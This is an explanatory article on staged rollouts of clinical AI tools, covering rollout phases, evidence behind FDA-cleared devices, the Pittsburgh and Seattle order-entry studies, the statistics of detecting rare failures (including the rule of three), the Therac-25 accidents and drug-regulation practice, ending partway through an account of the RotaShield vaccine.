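# Staged rollout of AI systems in clinical settings: why deployment is incremental and what it can reveal about rare failures

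## What a staged rollout is and why hospitals use one

A staged rollout is the release of a tool in planned steps, each with more patients, more sites or less human review than the one before. Hospitals, software companies and regulators often bring artificial intelligence into patient care this way. A typical rollout begins with tests on old medical records. The tool then goes through a silent trial, in which it runs on live patient data but clinicians do not see its output. Next, a pilot cohort, a limited group of patients or clinicians, uses the tool in real care. If the pilot goes well, the tool moves to general use. The conditions the tool must meet before each new step are called a stage gate. Careful hospitals also write a stopping rule in advance, which specifies the results that will pause or end the rollout.

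Even a carefully planned staged rollout can miss rare failures, meaning those that could seriously harm a patient but occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 uses. A use is one occasion on which the tool produces an output for one patient. A pilot may include only a few hundred patients, so a tool can pass every gate before anyone sees a failure that should have stopped the rollout.

Clinical AI includes tools that fail in quite different ways. Risk predictors use the medical record to estimate a patient's chance of some event. More than half of US hospitals deployed one of them, the Epic Sepsis Model, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) cite this evaluation as a warning in *1,357 AI medical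 devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Image-reading tools search scans and photographs for signs of disease, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that some already guide radiologists in interpreting mammograms (breast X-rays).

Note-writing tools turn a spoken consultation into a draft for the record. Singapore's National University Health System began piloting its own, MediVoice, in October 2024, and users correct the text before they file it, according to *The MediVoice implementation journey*. Advice tools answer patients' questions directly. The American company Included Health built one on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, with a route to human staff for riskier cases, and piloted it with half of its patients from June to August 2025. Other systems act without a clinician approving each output, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. Rollouts vary the amount of human review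 as well as the number of patients because a doctor who reads a draft note has a chance of catching an error in it, which is not possible when the software acts alone.

### The steps, and the drug trials behind them

Most accounts of the steps in a staged rollout borrow from drug research. Jacqueline You and four colleagues published a clear version with four phases in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) lists those phases alongside the four phases of a drug trial.

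| Phase | Drug | Clinical AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Small groups of people | Old records or silent running, with no influence on care | A language model screens past notes for patients who could join a trial |
| 2. Efficacy | Hundreds of people | Live data, with little or no output visible to staff | A model predicts admissions from the emergency department and staff do not see the result |
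| 3. Effectiveness | Larger groups, against standard care | Several clinical settings, against usual care | Stanford and Mass General Brigham pilot note-writing software across specialties |
| 4. Monitoring | Thousands of people, after marketing | General use, with continuing checks | Hospital teams read the comments clinicians leave when they override an alert |

In phase 1, the team compares the patients in the training data with the patients the tool will serve, and looks for groups it handles badly. In phase 2, the team checks that hospital data reach the model correctly and decides whether a nurse, a physician or a pharmacist will act on each output. Phase 3 adds outcomes beyond technical performance, such as the quality of the notes and burnout among clinicians. Part of phase 4 is watching for drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters how well a tool performs.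 This phase can end with the hospital removing the tool.

The scheme has no separate phase for the moment when a clinician first acts on an output for a real patient, arguably the riskiest moment in the sequence. In phase 2 the output mostly stays hidden, and by phase 3 the tool is already running in several settings. Other papers include such a step. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that labels structures during gallbladder surgery, places small live studies between silent running and any larger comparison. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* calls for a pilot in a limited setting, with stopping criteria written in advance.

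There is no standard list of rollout phases. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* tabulates schemes with three to seven phases. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* warns of a related problem, in which people cite studies of very different designs as though they all supported the same claims about clinical deployment. When a hospital or vendor announces that a tool is "in phase 2", the useful questions are who can see the output and who acts on it.

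The comparison with drugs holds in one important respect, which is that the number of people exposed rises only as evidence accumulates. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, also compare choosing an alert threshold to finding a drug's dose. A threshold that is too low gives staff too many false alarms, while one that is too high causes the tool to miss sick patients.

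The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because a pill stays chemically the same after its trials, while software and medical practice both change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose international definition changed in 2016 from general signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one, and a trial that spanned the change would have measured two different things. A model can also distort the data later used to retrain it. If its warnings lead doctors to treat high-risk patients early, those patients do well, and a model retrained on their records may underestimate the risk for similar patients.

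The comparison is weaker still for language models. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, point out that a model's behaviour shifts with users' prompts and habits even when the developer has frozen every parameter. They propose training, deploying and monitoring at the same time rather than in sequence, and testing the users and the interface as part of the system. This seriously challenges stage gates, which rely on the tool entering the next stage being the one the team tested. But the three researchers accept that the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and fully autonomous systems, which account for much of what worries people.

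A model's accuracy can vary between hospitals too. Fosset and colleagues describe a study of models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. A model that did well at the hospital where it was trained did little better than chance at another. Drug effects also vary between populations, but a drug that works at one hospital rarely loses nearly all its effect at another.

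A drug acts on the body, while most clinical AI acts through someone's decisions. Park and colleagues therefore conclude that studies should compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than compare clinicians with the tool itself. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* describes two randomised trials that support this conclusion. In one, by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve clinicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outperformed them. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, clinicians had targeted training and a workflow designed around the model, and their accuracy rose markedly. A good result at an early stage therefore applies to one version of the software, used in one place by staff who learned to use it in a particular way. Drug trial results usually apply at the next hospital too, but a hospital adopting an AI tool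 has to repeat at least some of the work.

### Reasons for going in steps

The simplest reason to stage a rollout is to limit how many patients a fault harms before someone discovers it. Suppose a fault harms one patient in every 200 uses. A pilot of 300 uses would harm one or two patients. If a hospital group introduced the tool everywhere at once and used it 50,000 times before anyone noticed, the same fault would harm about 250. Staging doesn't change the fault itself, and it limits the harm only if someone is looking for problems.

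A rollout is also easier to reverse while most of the hospital still works the old way. Staff remember the previous procedure, the old forms are still available, and no executive has yet committed a budget based on the result. Joseph Carcillo, a critical care physician in Pittsburgh whose experience with new hospital software is described below, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that administrators will not stop using a system they have paid a lot for unless some agency makes them.

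Hospitals need to check local fit and train users because AI tools differ from drugs. A tool's accuracy can depend on the site, so a hospital needs to see it run on its own patients. Its benefit can depend on the users, so someone has to teach them and then watch what they do. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, which deals with tools that explain operations to patients, recommends that clinicians observe how patients use the system during the pilot, stay easy to contact, and review each correction and override. This level of supervision is feasible for a small group but not for a whole hospital at once.

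The last reason for a staged rollout is that a hospital may otherwise commit to a tool with very little evidence. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) pathway. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but need not run a new clinical trial. The earlier product may itself have had little testing. Anbil and Khot note that US organisations may deploy in-house models without FDA certification, so tools that a hospital builds for its own use can skip even this step.

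Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for patient-outcome studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and used trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries to find matching publications. They found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices, or 0.2% of the total, had a trial whose main measure was something a patient would care about, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. The 1,059 radiology devices had three registered trials in total.

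The trials were also small. Nine of the 34 enrolled fewer than 100 people, and another 16 enrolled between 100 and 500. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34.

These counts are probably too low. The search could not find studies that companies did not publish, it did not look systematically for published studies outside the registry, and some FDA summaries were not available in full. The number of prospective trials may be overstated, though, because the abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective while the detailed breakdown lists four as retrospective. There was also no comparison group of ordinary devices, so the counts cannot show whether AI is worse than other medical equipment. But even with ten times as many trials, three in four devices would still have none.

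Faults in AI devices do surface after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis by Lee and others of 950 AI devices, in which 6% had a recall event, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing in stages: tests on diverse past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. That would be a large improvement, although a trial of 2,000 would still more likely than not miss a failure that occurs once in 5,000 uses. Until devices are tested in some such way, the first hospitals to adopt one will often be running its first real prospective test.

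### The case for switching everywhere at once

Many people who install hospital software think that launching it in stages makes things worse. Their experience comes mostly from electronic records and prescribing systems. Hospital Pharmacy Europe defines a "big bang" launch of such a system as one in which every ward goes live at the same moment and paper stops. A "rolling" launch takes two or three days, and a phased one takes weeks or months.

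The main objection to a phased rollout is the risk during the transition, when some wards use the old system and others use the new one. When a patient moves from a ward on paper to a ward on screens, somebody has to copy the drug chart across, and a copying error can cause a dose to be missed or given twice. A contributor to HIStalk, a health computing site, has seen very cautious organisations plan a phased installation and then change their minds, because the temporary workflows and repeated system changes looked riskier than switching everything at once. *Big-Bang EHR*, an opinion piece in Health Data Management, adds that if half the staff can stay on paper for months or years, it is hard to persuade anyone that the new system matters. If the tool works, a phased rollout also means some patients wait longer to benefit from it.

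Some evidence suggests that abrupt launches need not be dangerous. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 17 US hospital systems that switched to new electronic records in a single day, with 399 nearby hospitals as controls. Deaths within 30 days, readmissions and adverse events did not change between the 90 days before the switch and the 90 days after. The investigators excluded hospitals with staggered launches, so the study cannot show which approach is safer.

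The objection applies less to most AI tools than to electronic records. An electronic record replaces the channel through which everyone gives and receives orders, so it is awkward to have only half a hospital on the new system. Most AI tools are added to a system that already works. If one clinic has note-writing software and the clinic next door does not, the second clinic types its notes as before, and a patient who sees both is not harmed by the difference. The objection is stronger for tools that manage something wards share, such as a queue for beds or scans, where one team's priorities can push another team's patients down the list.

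### Pittsburgh and Seattle

The most often cited example of the dangers of a fast rollout predates modern AI. In six days, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved entirely to a commercial order-entry system, software in which doctors type orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them by hand. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether the system had reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the launch, 39 of 1,394 such children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After adjustment for other factors linked to mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the system in place (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

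The children's hospital in Seattle then installed the same software and saw no such rise in mortality. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) covered 2,533 admissions to the hospital's intensive care unit. Mortality was 4.22% in the 13 months before installation and 3.46% in the 13 months after, a drop that could be due to chance.

The two studies do not establish that Pittsburgh's fast launch caused deaths and Seattle's careful one did not. The Pittsburgh study included only children transported from elsewhere, wherever in the hospital they went, while the Seattle study included everyone in one intensive care unit, only 284 of whom had come from elsewhere. Mortality among those 284 fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which implies between 18 and 27 deaths in all, too few to rule out a modest rise, though a tripling would have been hard to miss.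 Neither study had a concurrent control group, and Pittsburgh's covered only five months after the launch, too short to include every season. In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) asked seven specialists to comment on the two papers, which were judged "almost non-comparable".

The fast launch in Pittsburgh also coincided with other changes. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter to the journal that had published the study, listed them. Staff could no longer send orders before the child had arrived and been registered. The hospital moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. Doctors were further from nurses when writing orders, and people's roles changed. Carcillo, a co-author of the original study, described intensive care orders that took 10 to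 20 clicks, and nurses who could no longer take urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bedside. Any of these changes could delay treatment for a very sick child, no matter how quickly the hospital launched the system.

Seattle could learn from Pittsburgh's mistakes. Leaders of the two hospitals met before the Seattle launch, according to a US government summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues. They settled on three measures, none of which concerned the pace of the rollout: standard order sets that were faster to enter, a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and an insistence that doctors and nurses keep talking face to face.

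A hospital in California makes it even harder to explain the outcomes by the speed of the rollout. Stanford's children's hospital launched software from the same vendor in a big bang in November 2007, and its mortality then fell by 20%, as its chief medical information officer, Christopher Longhurst, explained in Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010). This before-and-after comparison has the same weaknesses as the others. But the launch followed 18 months of planning, including simulations that resembled a silent trial, in which staff ran the system in parallel with paper. The hospital also held back one group of patients, keeping orders for critically ill premature babies on paper for six months after the launch because it could not register the babies fast enough.

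A slower launch might have saved children in Pittsburgh, though the death count would not have revealed the problem. Longhurst, in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), said the entire rise in deaths came in the first three months. A pilot of 50 transported children would have seen one or two deaths at the old rate and about three at the new one, a difference too small to tell from chance. But staff on a single pilot ward would have run into the blocked orders when the first critically ill child was on the way from another hospital.

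## How many patients it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a tool fails seriously in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a pilot of n uses shows at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in a pilot of 250 uses is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. Nearly four in five such pilots would miss it, and the tool would then fail about 50 times in its next 50,000 uses. A figure of 250 is realistic, since physicians in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals check the output for the first 250 patients in real time, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

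| Uses in the pilot | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper bound on the failure rate if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.01% |

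The chance of seeing at least one failure depends almost entirely on the number of patients (n) multiplied by the failure rate per patient (p), so the same percentages recur across different failure rates. If a failure occurs on average once in every 1,000 patients, a pilot with 1,000 patients has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. A pilot with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance.

### The rule of three

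In practice nobody knows p. At the end of a good pilot the hospital has a record of n uses without a failure, and it wants to know how bad the tool could still be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent uses show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 250 uses without a failure, the rule gives 1.2% and the exact calculation gives 1.19%.

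People in medicine know the rule mostly from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They recommend it for n above 30, since the approximation is less accurate below that.

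Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, the dye that radiologists inject to make a scan clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

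A bound of 1.2% still allows for a failure as often as one use in 83. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, where rare failures begin, a hospital needs 3,000 uses without a failure, and for 1 in 5,000 it needs 15,000. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. A hospital that had planned on 3,000 uses and saw one failure would therefore need about 4,700 in all, with no further failures, to reach the same bound.

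### When reviewers miss things

All this assumes that somebody notices every failure. A pilot may check only some of the outputs, and people miss some of the errors in those they do check. Let r be the share of uses that someone reviews. Let s be the reviewer detection rate, the share of the tool's serious errors that a human checking its output notices. A given use then produces a detected failure with probability p × r × s, and the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of detecting at least one becomes

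n ≈ 3 / (p × r × s)

Detecting a 1-in-1,000 failure requires 3,000 uses if reviewers read every output and catch every serious error. If they catch only 60% of serious errors, it requires 5,000, and if they also read only one output in five, 25,000. Incomplete review also raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record, to 3/(n × r × s), where n is the number of uses, r is the share reviewed and s is the detection rate. For example, 250 fully reviewed uses with a detection rate of 50% leave a bound of 2.4%. Any detection rate below 100% therefore reduces a pilot's effective size. The section on the first patients discusses how well reviewers do in practice.

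AI tools have an advantage over drugs here because their uses accumulate quickly. A busy hospital group could run a note-writing tool 30,000 times in weeks, whereas a drug trial of that size takes years. Reviewers' time then limits how many outputs can be checked. At three minutes per output, checking 3,000 uses takes 150 hours, and checking 30,000 takes 1,500 hours, most of one person's working year.

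The formula treats the reviewed uses as a random sample, but a hospital can catch more failures by reviewing the riskiest uses. If 10% of uses, such as prescriptions for blood thinners, carry most of the danger and reviewers read all of them, then r should be the share of failures that fall in that group, which could be far more than 10%. This only helps if the hospital has correctly guessed which uses are riskiest.

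The calculation also treats the detection rate, s, as one number, although reviewers find some errors much harder to spot than others. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit in which clinicians write down their own diagnosis and plan before they see the model's, and assessors then score both against a reference standard. The comparison is made case by case because clinicians and models tend to make errors on the same patients. If so, a detection rate measured on errors that humans spot easily will be too high for errors that clinicians would also make. The paper recommends about 1,000 adjudicated cases to expect ten serious harms at a rate near 1%. It sensibly treats this as a minimum, because ten harms in 1,000 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

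### Harms that also happen without the tool

Some failures can be traced to the tool without a comparison, such as a draft note that lists a drug nobody mentioned in the consultation. But most outcomes that matter to patients, such as death from sepsis, bleeding on anticoagulants and readmission, also happen in ordinary care without the tool. How often they do is called the background rate. When it is above zero, one bad outcome is little evidence that the tool caused harm, so the hospital has to compare a group with the tool and a group without it.

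Two conventions govern the size of such a comparison. The investigators accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level, here two-sided), and they want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (the power). With a harm rate of p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, each group needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

patients, where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two conventions. To see a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 patients per group. From 0.1% to 0.2% it takes about 23,500. The smaller study would expect about 23 harms in one group and 46 in the other, and so would the larger one, because the statistical work is done by the number of harms. A pilot with 250 patients per group and a background rate of 0.1% would expect a quarter of a case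 against half a case.

For a doubling of any small rate, the formula simplifies to about 23.5/p₁ patients per group, or 47/p₁ in total. Seeing a single failure with no background rate takes only 3/p patients, so needing a comparison makes the study roughly sixteen times larger. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) tabulates the same calculation for drugs, with 23,511 patients per group for a doubling from 1 in 1,000 and 117,697 for a doubling from 1 in 5,000. Larger effects take far fewer patients to detect, and a tenfold rise from 1 in 1,000 needs only 1,059 per group.

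The number of patients needed to detect a tool that harms one extra patient in 1,000 therefore depends on how often the same harm occurs without the tool. If it never does, 3,000 closely monitored uses will probably reveal it. If it already occurs in 1 patient in 1,000, the hospital needs 23,500 patients in each group. If it already occurs in 1 in 100, as many hospital complications do, the tool raises the rate from 1% to 1.1%, and the hospital needs about 163,000 patients in each group.

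Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A 2007 analysis that pooled many trials found heart attacks in about 36 per 10,000 patients in the comparison groups, with odds 1.43 times as high on the drug. A single trial would have needed about 30,000 patients per group to detect that difference. European regulators eventually suspended the drug, but any ordinary approval trial would have been too small to reveal the risk.

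A hospital can run a pilot with fewer patients by comparing the results with its own past records instead of with a group treated at the same time. This comparison has the same weakness as the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies, because it can't separate the effect of the software from anything else that changed between the two periods.

### Failures that come in clusters

The formulas also assume that uses are independent and that the pilot resembles later use. If the second assumption holds, clustered failures cause little trouble. Suppose all of a tool's failures involve one drug, which accounts for 1% of prescriptions, and the tool gets one in ten of those wrong. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and a random sample of 250 prescriptions still has a 22% chance of including a failure. The formulas become inaccurate when the pilot samples uses in clusters, as nearly all pilots do because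 they run at one or two sites.

Suppose that ten of 100 hospitals store laboratory results in a format the tool misreads. The tool fails once in 100 uses at those ten and never at the others, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If failures were spread evenly across all the hospitals, a pilot of 3,000 uses would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If all 3,000 uses take place at one hospital picked at random, the chance is only about 10%, because the hospital is unlikely to be one of the ten affected. With 300 uses at each of ten hospitals, the chance is about 65%, and with 30 uses at each of the 100 hospitals, it returns to 95%. For a fault of this kind, adding sites improves the chance of detection far more than adding patients at a site that already has the tool.

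Repeat patients cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If 50 patients each renew a prescription five times, the tool is used 250 times. But if it handles a patient correctly in January, it will probably handle the same patient correctly in February, so the effective sample size is closer to 50.

There is good evidence that language models' failures cluster. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a test of 34 models on the RadSaFE-200 benchmark, in which the dangerous errors were concentrated in a small set of questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models gave a high-risk wrong answer, and on the worst one, 97% did. The pattern persisted when the researchers gave the models supporting evidence or let them search for it. A pilot with few patients like those in the 15 questions will look safe,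 and checking one model against another won't help much, because strong models tended to give the same wrong answer.

Pilots often leave out rare, atypical and very sick patients on purpose. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that evaluations of clinical AI systematically underrepresent them. Researchers screen out urgent cases, let the system decline when its confidence is low, or use actors who recite a complete history. The paper's examples include AMIE, a conversational system from Google that took histories from 100 urgent care patients before their visits. Even if no failures occur in 100 patients, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, and that bound applies only to the kind of patient the study admitted. Including the sickest people in a first trial would be hard to defend ethically, but excluding them leaves the hospital with no evidence about them, however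 many other patients are enrolled.

### The Therac-25

Some failures occur only under conditions that may never arise in a pilot. The best documented case is the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine sold by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The two at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, are the ones relevant to pilots.

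The Tyler centre had used its machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first serious accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an accident put the risk below 0.6% per patient. Since patients come back for many sessions (the first victim was on his ninth), the centre had probably used the machine thousands of times, which would make the bound per use even lower.

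On March 21, 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron beam, a common slip. She was experienced and fast. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's documentation did not usefully explain, and a reading that suggested the dose was too small. She told the machine to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment.

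Leveson and Turner trace the fault to how parts of the program shared information. One part read the prescription as soon as data entry seemed complete and missed later edits, while another positioned the hardware according to the edited version. The two parts used different versions only if the operator made her correction quickly enough, and the software did not check for a mismatch.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the malfunction depended on how fast she typed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told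 him to type faster.

This case is awkward for staged rollouts because the danger grew with experience. The operator had become quicker over two years without an incident. A pilot would normally use people who were new to the machine, under observation and taking care, and those conditions are the least likely to trigger this fault.

An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug, which inexperienced users triggered. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class of students arrived, then the problem disappeared for months. The physicist Frank Borger eventually traced it to the unusual ways students edited the screen. Nobody was hurt because separate hardware kept the beam from turning on. A varied group of users can therefore reveal more than a long run with the same few, and a physical safeguard can prevent a fault from being fatal and give people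 time to investigate it.

Statisticians can estimate the chance of encountering a type of failure that nobody has seen yet, using a method that comes from counting species. If many of the animals a naturalist has seen belong to species that appeared only once, there are probably more species to find. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to AI in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their algorithm gives an upper bound on the chance that the next use will show a new type of failure. Unlike an ordinary bound, this bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops testing once it looks low enough.

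This method could be useful for clinical pilots, where minor failures of many kinds are common enough to count, though the researchers tried it on simulated data and records of coding software, not on patients. It still depends on the tests resembling real use, although Li and colleagues allow for a different mix of tasks if the developer knows how the mix differs. In Tyler, nobody could have corrected for typing speed because they didn't know it mattered.

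### Whether prior knowledge should count

One objection to the rule of three is that it leaves out what people knew before the pilot. After 250 uses without a failure, it gives the same 1.2% bound for a slightly improved version of a familiar tool as for an entirely new one, even though the hospital knows more about the familiar tool. Bayesian statisticians express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the pilot data.

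A prior can conveniently be expressed as *a* failures among *m* imaginary earlier patients. Its average failure rate is *a*/*m*, which becomes *a*/(*m* + *n*) after *n* real patients without a failure. Winkler and colleagues apply this to the contrast agent. They suppose that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with an average reaction rate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 imaginary patients. After 167 real patients with no reaction, the average falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper bound to 0.11%, about one sixteenth of the 1.8% given by the rule of three.

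That answer depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a second radiologist also starts from an average of 0.15% but holds the belief more firmly, as if she had seen 7.5 reactions in 5,000 patients. After the same 167 patients, her average is 0.145%. The two radiologists now differ nearly sevenfold, although they began with the same average and saw the same data. Winkler and colleagues found that the upper bound varied substantially across a wide range of prior strengths, though it never exceeded 0.4%. Choosing an "uninformative" prior, which is meant to assume no prior knowledge, doesn't solve the problem, because several standard ones exist and for these data they produce upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%.

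In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) separates the contribution of the data from that of the prior by asking how far a clean safety test, one with no failures, should shift the odds between a worse and a better failure rate. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. After a clean pilot of 250, someone who had thought the two lower rates equally likely would give 0.1% a probability of 47% and 0.05% a probability of 53%. When failures are rare, a Bayesian's confidence after a small clean pilot therefore comes mostly from the prior.

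Winkler and colleagues have a stronger argument when they object to using the upper bound as a best estimate. They became interested in the problem when an experimental blood test for newborns, which had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms, flagged co-author Smith's daughter. The rule-of-three upper bound on the false-alarm rate is supposed to be cautious, but using it made the disorder look less likely. It gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average from a reasonable prior.

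In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a simpler substitute for a best estimate of the risk after n uses without a failure. For 250 uses, it gives 0.16%. The formula is useful for rough planning but easy to over-interpret. In one of their examples, a hospital had two serious errors in 500 feeding-tube insertions, changed its procedure, and then had none in the next 125. The formula gives a new risk of 0.32%, compared with 0.4% before, which they take to suggest an improvement. But if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, there would still have been about a 61% chance of no errors in 125 insertions.

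For a clinical AI tool, the prior would have to come from earlier versions, other hospitals or the vendor. Model accuracy can fall sharply between hospitals, as it did for the schizophrenia models that Fosset and colleagues described, so evidence from elsewhere should be given less weight. The vendor also has a stake in the answer, and too strong a prior can lead people to dismiss evidence that should overturn it, as happened with the Therac-25. After an earlier overdose in Ontario, AECL modified the machines and told users that its analysis showed safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns a few months later, hospital staff considered her heating pad as a possible cause and X-rayed it. Their physicist later wrote that, given such an improvement, they did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned.

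### How drug regulators live with the gap

Drug regulators have known for decades that their trials are too small to find rare harms. Their standard is ICH E1, a 1994 guideline that Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on and the European Medicines Agency issued as *Population Exposure* (1995). For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening, it recommends that about 1,500 people in total take the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the guideline uses the rule of three to put the one-year risk at no more than 3%. It also states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

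Companies roughly follow the guideline on how many people to study before approval. Duijnhoven and colleagues examined 200 medicines approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010 and found that the median number of people studied was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for those aimed at rare diseases. About 80% of the medicines intended for long-term use met the guideline. A programme of 1,708 people has an 82% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction and a 16% chance of including a 1-in-10,000 one, though someone would still have to recognise it. Duijnhoven and colleagues want 1,000 to 1,500 people in the long-term studies. They don't ask for trials big enough to find rare harms, because these would delay new medicines longer than patients and doctors would accept. Regulators rely on surveillance after approval instead.

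That arrangement faced a severe test in 1998, when the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of dangerous diarrhoea in infants. The worry was intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. Trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines had recorded five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history from the CDC, the US public health agency. The CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, which would be about one case among those 7,000.

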